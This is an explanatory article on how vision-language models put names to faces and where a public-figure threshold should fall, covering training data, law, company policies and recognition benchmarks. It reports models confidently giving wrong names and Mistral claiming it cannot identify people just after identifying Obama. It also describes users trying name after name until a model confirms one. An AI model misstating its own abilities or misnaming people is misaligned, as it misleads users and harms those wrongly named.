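# Naming people of small, accidental or faded fame in photos: where a vision model's public-figure threshold should fall

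## How does a vision model put a name to a face, and who stands between famous and private?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes in images and text and answers in text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. People show these assistants photographs and ask what is in them and, fairly often, who is. Naming means stating who a person in an image is. Some assistants will name a film star but decline to name a stranger. The public-figure threshold is the point at which a system treats a person as public enough to name.

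Film stars and strangers are the easy cases. People whose fame is small, accidental or second-hand are harder, and four invented people will serve as examples. The first is a town councillor whose portrait is on the council's website and who appears in the local paper a few times a year. The second is a baker with 8,000 followers who films her loaves under the name of her shop. She is a micro-celebrity, a person who seeks and keeps a small audience, usually online. The third is a man whom a guest photographed asleep in his chair at a wedding in 2016. The picture spread around the world as a joke he never agreed to, which makes him an involuntarily viral person (a private person made widely known by an image or event they did not choose to publicise). The fourth is a film star's sister, a dentist who has walked a few red carpets with the star but otherwise lives privately.

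### How a caption ties a face to a name

A vision-language model learns names from its training data, which consists largely of web pictures and the words next to them, so nobody has to give it a list of celebrities. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes one such collection, CommonPool, which contains 12.8 billion samples from web snapshots of 2014 to 2022. Each sample pairs the address of an image with its alt text, the short description a web page attaches to a picture for readers who cannot see it. News photographs are especially useful for learning names because their captions tend to name the people in the frame. *Visually-Aware Context Modeling for News Image Captioning* (2023) reports a strong pattern of faces and names occurring together in collections of captioned news photos.

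The simplest model in which to watch the tie form is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a vector (a long list of numbers) and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training pushes the vector of each picture towards the vector of its own caption and away from the other captions in the batch. After enough pictures whose captions mention a certain actor, a new photo of that actor lands close to the actor's name. To get a name out, a user supplies a list of candidates and the model scores each one:

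P(name *i*, given the photo) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Here *s*ᵢ is the scaled cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way) between the photo and a phrase such as "a photo of" followed by name *i*. The candidates' probabilities add up to one, so some name always ranks first, even when the right name is missing from the list.

CLIP could name people in photos even though OpenAI did not train it on any special set of labelled faces. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) gave it about 8,000 photos of celebrities. It picked the right name 59.2% of the time from a list of 100 and 43.3% of the time from a list of 1,000. The model and these results are old, but the paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), already made a comparison that matters for people between famous and private.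 It compared CLIP's ability to name people with that of language models trained on internet text, which could often supply facts about "relatively minor public figures".

*Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2022) tested how often a face has to appear with its name in training before a model can name it. The researchers took a collection of 2.8 million captioned images, added photos of 100 actors with their names in the captions, and trained separate models in which each actor appeared 75, 50, 25, 10, 5 times or once. They then showed each model up to 30 photos of an actor and asked it to choose among 1,000 names, using 21 wordings of the question. They counted the actor as recognised if the model chose the right name for most of the photos under at least one wording. With ten captioned photos in training, the models recognised about two actors in three. With a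 single photo, one of the models recognised 24.9%. False alarms, where a model picked the right name for someone whose photos were not in its training data, stayed below 1.8%.

That single-photo result is striking but easy to over-read, because the test gives the model 21 tries at picking the correct name from 1,000 options, which is much easier than answering "who is this?" with no options. The collection was also tiny by industrial standards. When Hintersdorf and colleagues tested models trained on 400 million images, the models needed 25 to 50 photos of a person to recognise three people in five. The larger of those models did recognise more people than the smaller ones trained on the same data, and Agarwal and colleagues had predicted in a footnote that the number of photos needed per person should keep falling as models improve. The two papers don't establish whether, for a person with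 a dozen captioned photos, a bigger model's ability to learn from fewer photos outweighs the dilution of those photos in a bigger collection.

The shape of the curve is better established. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compared 34 models with the data behind them and found that accuracy on a concept rises in a straight line only as the number of training examples multiplies. In symbols, accuracy is roughly *a* + *b* · log(*n*), where *n* is the number of examples. If going from 10 photos to 100 buys a certain gain, buying the same gain again takes 900 more. Most of their concepts were things like birds and aircraft, but they also had models draw portraits of named people and asked six volunteers to judge the likenesses, and the same trend appeared. (That tests drawing a face from a name, the reverse of naming, and six judges is not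 many.)

The captions on a person's photos matter as much as the number of photos, and they differ across these four people. The councillor has few photos, but most of them probably carry the right name. The baker has hundreds, with captions about rye and sourdough, so a model might connect her face with her shop but never with her name. Thousands of copies of the 2016 picture exist, nearly all captioned with a joke, so a model could easily recognise the picture without having a name for the person in it. The captions on the sister's red-carpet photos carry the star's name, so training on them teaches a model the wrong name for her. All of this is inferred from how the training works, since nobody has measured these four cases.

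### What happens inside a chat model

A chat assistant does not need a list of candidates to name a face. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. An image encoder, often CLIP, turns the photo into features, and a small connecting layer converts those features into the same kind of tokens that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image tokens and the question together. To answer a question such as "who is this person's spouse?", the model has to identify the face and then retrieve a fact about the person.

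To find out where the first step happens, Cohen and colleagues swapped the image tokens of one subject for those of another partway through the computation and checked which name came out. Up to the middle layers, the models gave the name belonging to the swapped-in image. The swap stopped affecting the name only at layer 17, 20 or 24, depending on the model. Identification therefore finishes late and leaves few layers for the second step. For subjects it could identify, one of the models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 45.3% of factual questions correctly when given the subject's name and 27.6% when given a picture instead. For a newer model, Qwen2-VL, the gap was about four points. The typical mistake, which is relevant to the film star's sister, was to give the subject's own name when asked for the subject's spouse, parent, sibling or child.

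Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, studied the same process by decoding the image tokens into words layer by layer. For things the model can recognise, the decoded words go from unrelated to roughly right to exact, but for unknown things they never settle. The researchers also tested whether models could match a face to the same person among four others. The smallest model they tested (Qwen3VL-2B) answered correctly 77.1% of the time for celebrities it had already recognised, and 41.1% for faces of people who do not exist. When the researchers compared the model's internal features directly instead of using its answers, they found the right match 97.2% of the time for the celebrities and 70.8% for the non-existent people. So a model holds a fair amount of information about a stranger's face that it cannot put into words. It has no name to attach to that information,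 but there are several ways to supply one.

### Face search, context and the web

The discussion so far has covered recognition by face, in which a model names someone from facial appearance alone and the name is stored in the model's own weights. A face search is a service, such as Clearview AI or PimEyes, that matches an uploaded face against a database of collected photos. The software turns each face into a vector, measures its distance to every stored vector and returns the nearest. *Inserting Faces inside Captions* (2024) notes that a captioning model needs a significant number of training images of every person it is to name, while face identification can pick someone out of thousands from a few stored pictures. Adding a person to a model's weights also means training it again, as *Towards Identity-Aware Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2024) points out, whereas adding one to a face search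 only takes a new row in the database. The baker and the sister are therefore protected by their obscurity from recognition by the model, but hardly at all from a face search.

The size of the database determines whom such a system can name. *Seeing Candidates at Scale* (2026), a study of political images on Instagram, used a closed list, meaning a fixed set of people whom a recognition service is allowed to name. The software compared each face with stored portraits of leading election candidates, so it could not identify a passer-by in the background. A database can also be personal. Meta wrote, but never released, code called NameTag for its smart glasses. According to SAN's *Meta adds facial recognition code for its smart glasses without telling anyone*, it would match faces against data stored on the wearer's phone. A spokesman said that the company was not building a central face database.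 Meta reportedly removed the code on 5 June 2026, a day after Wired described it (Dellinger, 2026, *Meta Removes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses, Is Mad About it*). Researchers have also put the personal list inside the model. In *Parametric Multimodal User Memory* (2026), a user registers a few faces with names. Given a new photo of one of these people, the model recalls the name and, from the name, a fact about that person.

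Recognition by context means naming someone from evidence other than the face, such as a caption, a name tag or a shirt number. When the councillor sits behind a nameplate, an assistant can read it aloud without analysing the face. The two kinds of recognition are hard to separate in practice. The recognition signal that *GraphSeer* (2026) extracts from a model mixes appearance with any text visible in the picture, and Cohen and colleagues found that models inferred a subject's native language from a French national team shirt. Context can also help identify a person when no name is visible. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) cites a test on photos of people at private homes, in which OpenAI's o3 model, with web search and an image zoom, located the typical photo to within 1.09 kilometres. A location can be nearly enough to identify someone standing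 in front of her own bakery.

The last route is to look the picture up. An assistant with search tools sends the image to a search engine and reads the results. *Securing the Floor and Raising the Ceiling* (2026) gives its search agent typical instructions, which are to take the relevant element from the image results, such as a face, a logo or some text, and then decide whether a text search is needed to finish the answer. Image search affects the man in the 2016 photo more than anyone else. A model may have learned the joke but not his name, but a search for copies of the picture could turn up a page that explains who he is, and the assistant would only have to repeat it.

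### What a model can recognise and what it may say

Ability and permission are separate things, and the clearest demonstration comes from 2023. Before OpenAI released image input for GPT-4, one of its researchers told the New York Times that the model could identify public figures such as people with a Wikipedia page, though it did not match faces across the internet as Clearview and PimEyes do; Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* carries her account. The version that went on sale would not do it. In OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) the company reports that further training made the model refuse more than 98% of requests to identify a person and brought its accuracy on them down to 0%. The test photos included celebrities, members of Congress and, for "semi-private and private individuals", OpenAI's own employees. The rule drew no distinction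 among them. It had no public-figure threshold at all, and the company itself listed as an open question whether a model should identify someone like Alan Turing. (Companies have since gone different ways.)

A refusal is therefore poor evidence that an assistant cannot identify someone. An assistant that declines to name the councillor may be unable to identify her, or may be able to but have a rule against naming her. Asking the assistant does not help much. *MMPB* (2025), a test of how well models keep track of people and things that a user has introduced to them, reports evasive answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and prints the model's explanation, which cites safeguards against misidentification and harassment. That explanation may be accurate, but it is also model output, so it is not independent evidence of why the answers were evasive.

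Some designers define a public figure partly by whether a model can recognise the person. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) uses a model to filter photographs for a dataset. The filter removes clear faces of private individuals and keeps public figures, whom its instructions describe as politicians, celebrities, athletes or widely known influencers "whom you can reasonably recognize or name". There is no category in between. The recognition test is also circular, because the baker counts as private until a better model recognises her, and then she becomes a public figure without having done anything. This may be good enough for filtering a dataset, but as a rule for naming people it would leave the decision to whoever collected the training data.

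### Exposure, misnaming and withholding

A system that names people can go wrong in three ways. One is exposure, the harm of correctly naming someone who should have stayed unnamed. The man at the wedding would be exposed if a stranger uploaded the old picture and the assistant named him, ending ten years of anonymity. The sister could just as easily be exposed if a patient idly asked about a photo and the assistant gave both her name and her famous relative's.

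*Contrastive Privacy* (2026) shows how confidently a vision model can give the wrong person's name. Its researchers obscured parts of a photograph that included Leonardo DiCaprio and asked Gemini 3 Pro to identify the people in it. The model named Nigel Farage and Tucker Carlson, and made different guesses when the researchers repeated the question. It could also find reasons, after the fact, why DiCaprio might be in the picture, which should worry anyone who asks an assistant "is this so-and-so?" and trusts a well-argued yes. Obscured photos are a hard test, so this is weak evidence about error rates on clear ones. But a wrong name harms the person named. If an assistant says that a picture of a brawl outside a pub shows the councillor, it creates a problem for her even though she was never there.

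Withholding means declining to name someone when the user has good reason to want the name. For example, a resident who photographs the platform at a public meeting may want to know which councillor has just spoken against the new school. Blind users have this need throughout the day. By September 2023, about 16,000 blind and low-vision people were testing a GPT-4 tool from Be My Eyes, which makes aids for them, and many asked to know what the people around them and in their social media feeds looked like. OpenAI agreed to let the tool describe faces without naming them, and wrote that it hoped to eventually find a way for blind people to identify others as sighted people do.

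Lowering the threshold, so that a model names less famous people, reduces withholding and increases exposure. It probably also increases misnaming, because the newly covered people have the fewest captioned photos of anyone the model names. A model that starts naming councillors will name some of them wrongly, and the resident at the meeting can't tell which names are wrong.

### The legal words for people in between

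In the United States, the legal terms for separating public from private people come from defamation, the law of false statements that damage a reputation. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials who sue over statements about their official conduct have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The Supreme Court later extended the requirement to public figures, and in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) it explained who counts as one.

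An all-purpose public figure is so widely famous that they count as public on every subject. A limited-purpose public figure has entered a particular public controversy, or been drawn into one, and counts as public for that controversy only. The Court also allowed that someone might become a public figure involuntarily, through no purposeful action, but thought such cases must be exceedingly rare. Everyone else is a private person, who can win damages for actual injury by proving a lesser degree of fault, which in most states is negligence. The Court treated Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer who had written books and held civic posts, as a private person, though it accepted that he was well known in some circles.

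Under that scheme, the councillor is very likely a public official in her council work. The film star is an all-purpose public figure, but the sister does not inherit that status. The baker is hard to place because selling bread to 8,000 people is not obviously a public controversy. The man at the wedding is hard to place for the same reason, even though the term "involuntary public figure" seems to fit him.

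European judges sort people into fewer categories. When a person complains that a publication has invaded their private life, the European Court of Human Rights weighs their right to privacy against freedom of expression case by case, so the same person can win over one photograph and lose over another. In two 2012 judgments, *Von Hannover v. Germany (No. 2)* and *Axel Springer v. Germany*, the court listed the factors it considers: whether the publication contributes to a debate of general interest, how well known the person is and what role they play in public life, how they have behaved towards the press before, how the publisher obtained the picture or information, and the publication's content and consequences.

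The American categories determine what a person must prove when suing over a publication, and the European test determines whether a publication went too far. Neither decides whether software may name a face. Defamation law covers false statements, so it could help someone who was misnamed but not the man at the wedding, whose complaint would be that the assistant named him correctly. Separate laws on biometric data, some with no exception for famous faces, govern the collecting and matching of faces.

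## Which people do today's systems agree to name?

The law leaves most of this decision to the companies that build the systems, and their choices differ widely. Anthropic and Amazon tell developers that their chat models will not name anyone in a picture. OpenAI also trained its first widely available image-reading model to refuse, and has since published a rule about public figures that does not mention faces. In a small test in 2025, models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba all named Barack Obama. Some older recognition services name only people on a closed list. Google published its definition of who could be on its list, so outsiders can read and dispute that public-figure threshold.

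### Models that name nobody

According to Anthropic's documentation, developers cannot use Claude to name people in images, and the model will refuse if they try. Amazon's documentation lists a similar restriction for Nova, its family of chat models, which also covers documents and videos. Neither company makes an exception for celebrities, so a user should get the same answer for a picture of the film star as for one of the councillor.

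Such a rule is harder to write than it looks, because users can get a name indirectly. The system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude in 2024, which is text the company puts before every conversation, dealt with some of these methods. It told Claude to answer as if it were completely face blind and never to hint that it recognised someone. If a user supplied a name, Claude could talk about the person with that name but should not confirm that the picture showed them. Otherwise, a user could try one name after another until Claude confirmed one.

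OpenAI closed a similar gap in GPT-4V, its 2023 image-reading model. The model refused to name people and, according to OpenAI, also refused to judge whether two pictures showed the same person. If someone has a labelled photo of the baker and a street scene with a woman who might be her, a model that answers "yes, they are the same person" has in effect named the woman in the street.

The tests behind GPT-4V's refusal rate used OpenAI's own employees to represent everyone who wasn't a public figure. Employees of an AI company are not much like a town councillor or a baker with an audience, and OpenAI reported a single refusal rate for all the groups combined. That was good enough for checking a rule that treats everybody alike. But the test set had hardly any variety among people who fall between private individuals and public figures, which a company would need if it wanted to name some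 people and not others.

OpenAI's accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about one time in five. The reported score of zero therefore means that the model refused to choose, and it does not show how many of the faces the model could have named.

OpenAI called its refusals on pictures of people "fairly broad but imperfect" and planned to refine them. Some users evidently wanted names. In a sample of requests from July and August 2023, a fifth asked for general explanations of an image. OpenAI listed "who is this?" among the examples but did not say how many of these requests were for a name. It also left open whether a model should identify a public figure such as Alan Turing, who is about as easy a case as there is. He died in 1954, his portrait is in textbooks, and naming him exposes nobody. Under a rule against naming anyone, a model would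 still refuse to identify him for a pupil who photographed his portrait in a textbook, unless it could read the caption.

### OpenAI's rule on private information

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The privacy section of the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) tells the model to decline requests for private or sensitive details about a person, even if those details can be found online. What counts as private depends partly on context. For public figures, the model should be able to give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

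In the main example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address, and the model should give the contact details of the mayor's office. Refusing on the ground that even public figures have privacy would violate the Spec. The user then asks for the mayor's personal mobile number, which the model should decline to give.

The Spec gives the section root authority, the highest of its five levels. Neither a user nor a developer who builds an app on OpenAI's models can switch it off, so a local newspaper couldn't instruct its newsroom assistant to ignore the rule. OpenAI can't suspend it for one product through a system message either.

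The section does not discuss photographs. In the mayor example, the user already knows the person's name or office and wants facts about them. Someone who uploads a face is trying to find out who the person is, and a name can be more revealing than a phone number because it makes everything else about the person easy to look up. The section therefore does not answer OpenAI's own question about Turing. Together with the other examples, it does give some idea of how the company thinks about people between famous and private.

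In one of them, a user wants a list of estate agents in Plano, Texas, who specialise in homes. The model should supply it, with contact details, and refusing in order to protect "the privacy of private individuals" is again a violation. The agents advertise, though they are not famous. The baker advertises too, so by the same reasoning a model should be willing to give her shop's address. Whether it should give her name is less certain, because she advertises the shop and not herself. In another example, a user asks for the emails, home addresses, phone numbers and credit card details of employees at a company called Acme. The model should withhold the private details and suggest a more acceptable way to contact them.

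The councillor would do well under the test for public figures, because her name and portrait are on the council's website and naming her at a public meeting is unlikely to harm her. But she must first count as a public figure, and the example of the mayor of Toronto, who governs a city of about three million people, does not settle how minor an office the rule covers. The wording about information available online matters most for the man asleep at the wedding. A web page that explains who he is would not by itself make his name fair to repeat. None of the privacy section's examples involves a relative of someone famous, so the sister's case remains open.

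The Spec is more permissive about material that a user supplies. If a user uploads a directory of former students and asks for a table of names and phone numbers, the model should produce it, since the user already has the information. A caption or nameplate in an uploaded photo is similar. On this reading, a model would often be allowed to identify someone from context even when it could not identify them by face, although the Spec does not discuss this.

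All of this extends a rule written for other questions. OpenAI says the public Spec may not include every detail of its policies, so there could be a separate, unpublished instruction about faces. The company also says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

OpenAI has revised the Spec three times since October 2025, but its summaries of the first two revisions and two news reports on the third mention no change to the rule on public figures. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18, and the August 2026 revision dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and honesty about what a model can do. A larger revision on 29 October 2026 reorganised the document around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty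 and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a new section tells the model to use context, memory and personalisation in proportion and with respect for privacy.

The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec changed its explanation of what root rules are for. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts similar overall, but noticed that the explanation now puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information" and on breaking the law. He thought this a change for the worse because it puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm.

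One of the new examples he discusses bears indirectly on naming. A user asks the model to order pad thai, and the model can see from an old email that the user once told a different restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask before telling the new restaurant. Adding the note silently counts as a mistake, even though it might prevent a medical emergency, because the user gave the information only to the other restaurant. The example is about a user's own data, and OpenAI has not applied it to faces. But the man at the wedding could make much the same complaint, that his name did not become available to everyone who later saw the joke just because the guests knew who he was.

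### Six models and four pictures

A model may name people its written rules don't mention, or refuse to name people they seem to allow, so its behavior is evidence too. In July 2025 Max Woolf, who writes the blog minimaxir, compared how six models behaved. He first asked three consumer assistants who was in a photo of Obama from the 2008 presidential campaign. ChatGPT and Claude refused to identify him, while Gemini named him.

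Woolf pointed out that the companies' public usage policies did not obviously require the refusals. OpenAI's policy barred users from compromising the privacy of others, and Anthropic's had a similar line about privacy and identity. Neither seems to cover a president at a campaign event. Woolf also found nothing specifically about privacy in Claude's system prompt of the time. The face-blindness instruction of 2024 was no longer there, and Claude still refused, so the behaviour presumably came from its training.

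He then sent four pictures to six models through a programming interface, which let him tell every model to name all the notable people in the image from left to right. The pictures were the Obama photo, Woolf's profile picture, a photo of Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan walking in Prague, and a poster for a superhero film showing four actors in costume.

| Model | Obama | Woolf | Zuckerberg and Chan | Film poster |
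|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Declined | Declined | Declined | Declined |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Described the scene | Described his jacket | Declined | Named the film but not the actors |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Named him | Found nobody notable | Named both | Named all four |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | Named him | Found nobody notable | Named both in the wrong order | Guessed, mostly from the cast of an earlier film |
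| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral) | Named him | Replied that it could not identify people | Named him, and gave her another woman's name | Gave five names, all wrong |
| Qwen 2.5-VL (Alibaba) | Named him | Found nobody notable | Named both | Gave the characters' names |

Woolf's own picture is the closest that the test comes to the baker. He calls himself not notable, but he publishes under his own name and has used the same profile picture since 2018, and an image search for his name brings it up. No model named him. Three replied that they found nobody notable, which could mean either that they didn't recognise him or that they did and judged him too obscure to mention. The instruction didn't define "notable", so it left the threshold to each model. Mistral replied that it could not identify people in images, although it had just identified Obama. Woolf suspected that the model fell back on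 a trained refusal when it had no name to offer. A user who saw only the second reply would have been misled about what the model does.

The photo of Zuckerberg and Chan shows how models handle a less famous person pictured with a more famous one. Four models tried to name her, and two got it right. Llama gave both names but in the wrong order, which, taken literally, put her name on his face. Mistral called her Sheryl Sandberg, Meta's former chief operating officer, who appears in many photos with Zuckerberg and, as Woolf notes, looks nothing like Chan. Mistral seems to have relied on who was beside her rather than on her face. A model could similarly mistake the film star's sister for an actress who often stands next to the star on red carpets. However, Chan runs a large philanthropic organisation with her husband, and Woolf regards her as very notable in her own right. She is therefore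 not a private relative, and the result is weak evidence of how these models would have treated someone like the dentist.

The poster showed that a model may be willing to name people without being able to do it correctly. It came out in April 2025, after the training data for models such as Gemini had ended, so Woolf expected that none of them could have learned it with its caption. Gemini still named all four actors. Llama and Mistral recognised the film series, but that context misled them into naming actors from earlier versions who weren't in the picture. After trying more images, which he could not publish for copyright reasons, Woolf estimated Gemini's accuracy on public figures at roughly above 90%. If that is anywhere near correct, the best model in the test could still give users a wrong name fairly often.

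Four pictures are too few to establish an error rate, and Woolf did not test xAI's Grok or Microsoft's Copilot. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its release notes, and every company in the table has since released newer models, which may refuse more or less often. The results are best read as evidence that in mid-2025 companies with similar technology set quite different limits on whom their models would name. Woolf was unhappy with the refusals to name public figures, but he also worried that if models improve and their rules relax, they may begin to name people who are not public figures, and nobody has settled how notable a person must be to be named.

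### Services that work from a closed list

A service that names only people on a closed list should leave everyone else unnamed, however many photos of them are online. This protects the baker and the man at the wedding no matter how good the model is. But the service can still give a stranger the name of a listed actor they look like.

Film and television companies are the main customers for these services. A broadcaster may want to find every scene with a certain actor in decades of footage, which would take far too long by hand. Google introduced a celebrity recognition service for this purpose in 2019. It defined celebrities as people whose main profession involves voluntarily being the subject of public media attention. Google offered the service only to customers it had approved, chiefly media and entertainment companies, and intended it for professionally produced images and video.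 People on its list of celebrities could ask to be removed.

The definition excludes more people than it may seem to. The sister has walked red carpets willingly, but her profession is dentistry. The baker seeks attention too, but mostly to sell bread, so a reviewer would have to decide whether her profession is baking or making videos. With 8,000 followers, it is surely baking. The man at the wedding did not seek attention. A councillor has chosen a public role, but her work is local government, media attention comes with it, and many councillors have a different main job. The word "profession" makes the test unusually firm, because someone's profession changes slowly and others can check it. It also means the definition ignores whether the public has a reason to know who a person is, so a minor actor qualifies more easily than the official who decides where a new school goes.

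Google commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), a non-profit consultancy that advises companies, and has credited the assessment with helping to shape these limits. BSR did the work while Google was still preparing the product, so its advice could affect who went on the list and who could buy access. BSR published a summary in October 2019.

Google also paid for the assessment. Assessments of this kind are meant to establish how a company can release a product responsibly, and a consultancy is less free than an outside critic to conclude that the company should not release it. The payment matters less for the definition of a celebrity, because anyone can read it and judge whether it is narrow. But outsiders have to take largely on trust whether Google vets its customers strictly or removes people promptly when they ask.

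Amazon covers more kinds of people than Google. The celebrity feature of Rekognition, its image analysis service, dates from 2017 and covers people in entertainment, sport, business and politics. Amazon describes the list by these fields rather than by a test of what makes someone a celebrity. The list therefore includes people in business and politics who would not meet Google's definition, such as a chief executive whose job is to run a company and who may dislike publicity. For each match, the feature returns a name, a confidence score and, where available, links to pages about the person. Ordinary Amazon cloud customers can use it without the special approval that Google required.

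Rekognition also lets customers build and search their own collections of faces, so a customer can name someone missing from Amazon's celebrity list by adding that person's photo to a private collection. A developer who sends a film star's photo to Nova, Amazon's chat model, should get a refusal, but can get the name from Rekognition with the same account. One argument for the difference is that a chat model can learn any face that appears with a name in its training data, whereas Amazon chooses in advance whom the celebrity feature covers.

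Microsoft's list is far larger than the thousands of people on Google's. According to the documentation for its Azure video analysis service, it covers about a million faces, drawn from sources such as IMDb (a database of films and the people who make them), Wikipedia and the leading influencers on LinkedIn. With a list that size, appearing in one of the sources effectively defines who counts as a celebrity. IMDb lists extras and camera assistants as well as stars. If the film star's sister once had a few lines in one of the star's films, she could have an entry too, with no sign that she has been a dentist ever since. In June 2022 Microsoft began requiring customers to apply for access to celebrity recognition, as part of wider restrictions on its facial recognition products. This requirement limits who can ask for a name without changing how famous the people on the list are.

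A closed list can be based on public duties as easily as on fame. *Seeing Candidates at Scale*, for example, used a list of election candidates. Most of those politicians would probably not meet Google's definition of a celebrity, and a film archive would have no reason to include them in its list.

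## How well do models recognise people who are only slightly known?

There is no list of the people a chat model can recognise, so finding out whether it could name a councillor means testing it. Researchers mostly test on film stars, partly because there are many photos of them and partly to avoid testing on private people. The few tests that include less famous people suggest that recognition falls steeply for those who are not internationally famous, and that some models then give a wrong name instead of none.

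### How many photos a model needs

Hintersdorf and colleagues found that 25 to 50 captioned training photos were enough for three people in five to be recognised, but this probably overstates how well a large model could recognise the councillor from a single snapshot. The researchers pooled the model's answers over up to 30 pictures of each person, whereas someone who asks an assistant about a face usually uploads one. In one of the large models, extra test pictures helped when a person had fewer than about 125 photos in training, but made little difference above that.

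Hintersdorf and colleagues had trouble finding people who were missing from the collection of 400 million images. All 507 actors they first checked appeared by name in the captions. They then picked 18 European actors who were unlikely to appear in English-language films or series, and ten of those appeared in the captions too. That left eight people as a control group, so the false-alarm rate of zero they report for the large models is based on those eight. They also counted names in captions without checking that each photo showed the person named, so the photo counts are approximate.

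Caldarella, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *The Phantom Menace*, asked five freely downloadable models about 25,000 photos of 500 celebrities, without offering any names to choose from. They first removed 1,171 photos in which software could read the person's name. The best model, LLaVA-1.5, named 9.6% of the photos correctly when asked who the "celebrity" was. When asked who the "person" was, it averaged 4.1%, though that figure varied a lot with the exact wording. The word "celebrity" implies that there is a name to find. It may also encourage guessing, but the researchers counted only correct names, so their results don't show how often the models gave wrong ones. Even when asked only to describe the picture, models gave the right name for up to 1.4% of photos.

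The models most often named the celebrities whose names occur most often in LAION-5B, the largest openly available collection of captioned images. Later training on data without names did not remove this knowledge. LLaVA and PaliGemma, which were trained only on anonymised data in that stage, named people about as often as two BLIP-2 models whose later training included some 2,000 captions with celebrities' names.

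Caldarella and colleagues then tried to separate the face from its surroundings by cutting each celebrity out of the photo and pasting the figure onto an unrelated landscape. This lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate only from 9.6% to 8.8%, so the model relied little on backgrounds such as football pitches and red carpets. But reducing each face to a ten-by-ten grid of blocks had an equally small effect on that model, and one BLIP-2 model did slightly better with the blocks than without them. Either a very coarse face is enough, or the models also use hair, build and clothing. Blurring a face is therefore weak protection against a model that can already recognise the person, and it would probably do even less for the man asleep at the wedding, whose whole picture is familiar.

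How often a person appears in the training images seems to matter more than their profession. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) found that image generators' likenesses of politicians and celebrities improved along much the same curve as the number of training images rose. The study tested drawing faces rather than naming them, but its result gives no reason to expect that holding public office makes a face easier to learn.

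### Fame that stops at a border

A person can be famous to 80 million people and still be almost unknown to a model. Peinl and Tischler (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Language Models on German Factual Data*, tested open models on 153 pictures of people well known in Germany, among them the singer Helene Fischer, the footballer Toni Kroos and the Bavarian politician Markus Söder. For comparison they used 99 pictures of internationally known people such as Beyoncé and Usain Bolt. These are results for five of the models, with the questions in English:

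| Model | German celebrities named correctly | International celebrities named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 17.2% | 92.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 9.4% | 84.8% |
| Pixtral 12B | 6.5% | 80.8% |
| InternVL 2.5 38B | 3.9% | 48.5% |
| MiniCPM 2.6 | 0.0% | 24.2% |

Asking in German made little difference (Qwen2.5-VL's score on the German celebrities rose to 18.3%), so the language of the question is not the cause. The problem was not a general weakness on German subjects either, since Qwen2.5-VL recognised 88.9% of German sights and most of the models did about as well on German cars as on foreign ones. The InternVL model with 38 billion parameters scored only slightly better on the German faces than the 8-billion version.

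The two groups of celebrities are not equally famous, which is the main weakness of the comparison. Peinl and Tischler say that they included some lesser-known Germans to balance the dataset, and that they did not test how many of the faces German people would recognise. Part of the gap is therefore due to fame rather than nationality. Still, the best model named fewer than one in five of the German celebrities, so a rule that counted people as public only if the model recognised them would class most of them as private.

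The accuracy figures don't distinguish "I don't know" from a wrong name, a difference that matters a great deal to the person in the photo. In a small trial, Shahgir and colleagues showed the 14-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 four photos each of six world-famous men and told it to reply with a name in a fixed sentence. It named Barack Obama and Donald Trump correctly every time. On the other 16 photos it gave one correct name, said twice that it didn't know, and gave 13 wrong names. It called Lionel Messi "Cristiano Ronaldo" twice. For two members of the South Korean band BTS it offered mostly Korean names, all wrong. The instruction left the model little room to decline, so an ordinary question might produce fewer guesses. But the errors were plausible, and a user who didn't already know the answer would have had trouble spotting them.

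Politicians have received less attention. In *Seeing Candidates at Scale*, GPT-4o recognised leading candidates in Instagram pictures more accurately than FaceNet512, a conventional face-matching model. Both struggled with face masks, distance and movement. For a few sharp portraits, GPT-4o replied that it could not identify people in images, and the researchers scored those replies as failures to recognise the candidate. Leading candidates are also far better known than councillors, so the result is weak evidence of how well models recognise local politicians.

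### A test with four levels of visibility

*PII-VisBench* (Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare famous people with obscure ones. It uses 200 faces, 50 at each of four levels of visibility. High-visibility people are known globally. Medium-visibility people, such as regional celebrities and academics, have a smaller presence online. Low-visibility people are real, but an image search for them finds almost nothing. The zero-visibility faces are computer-generated.

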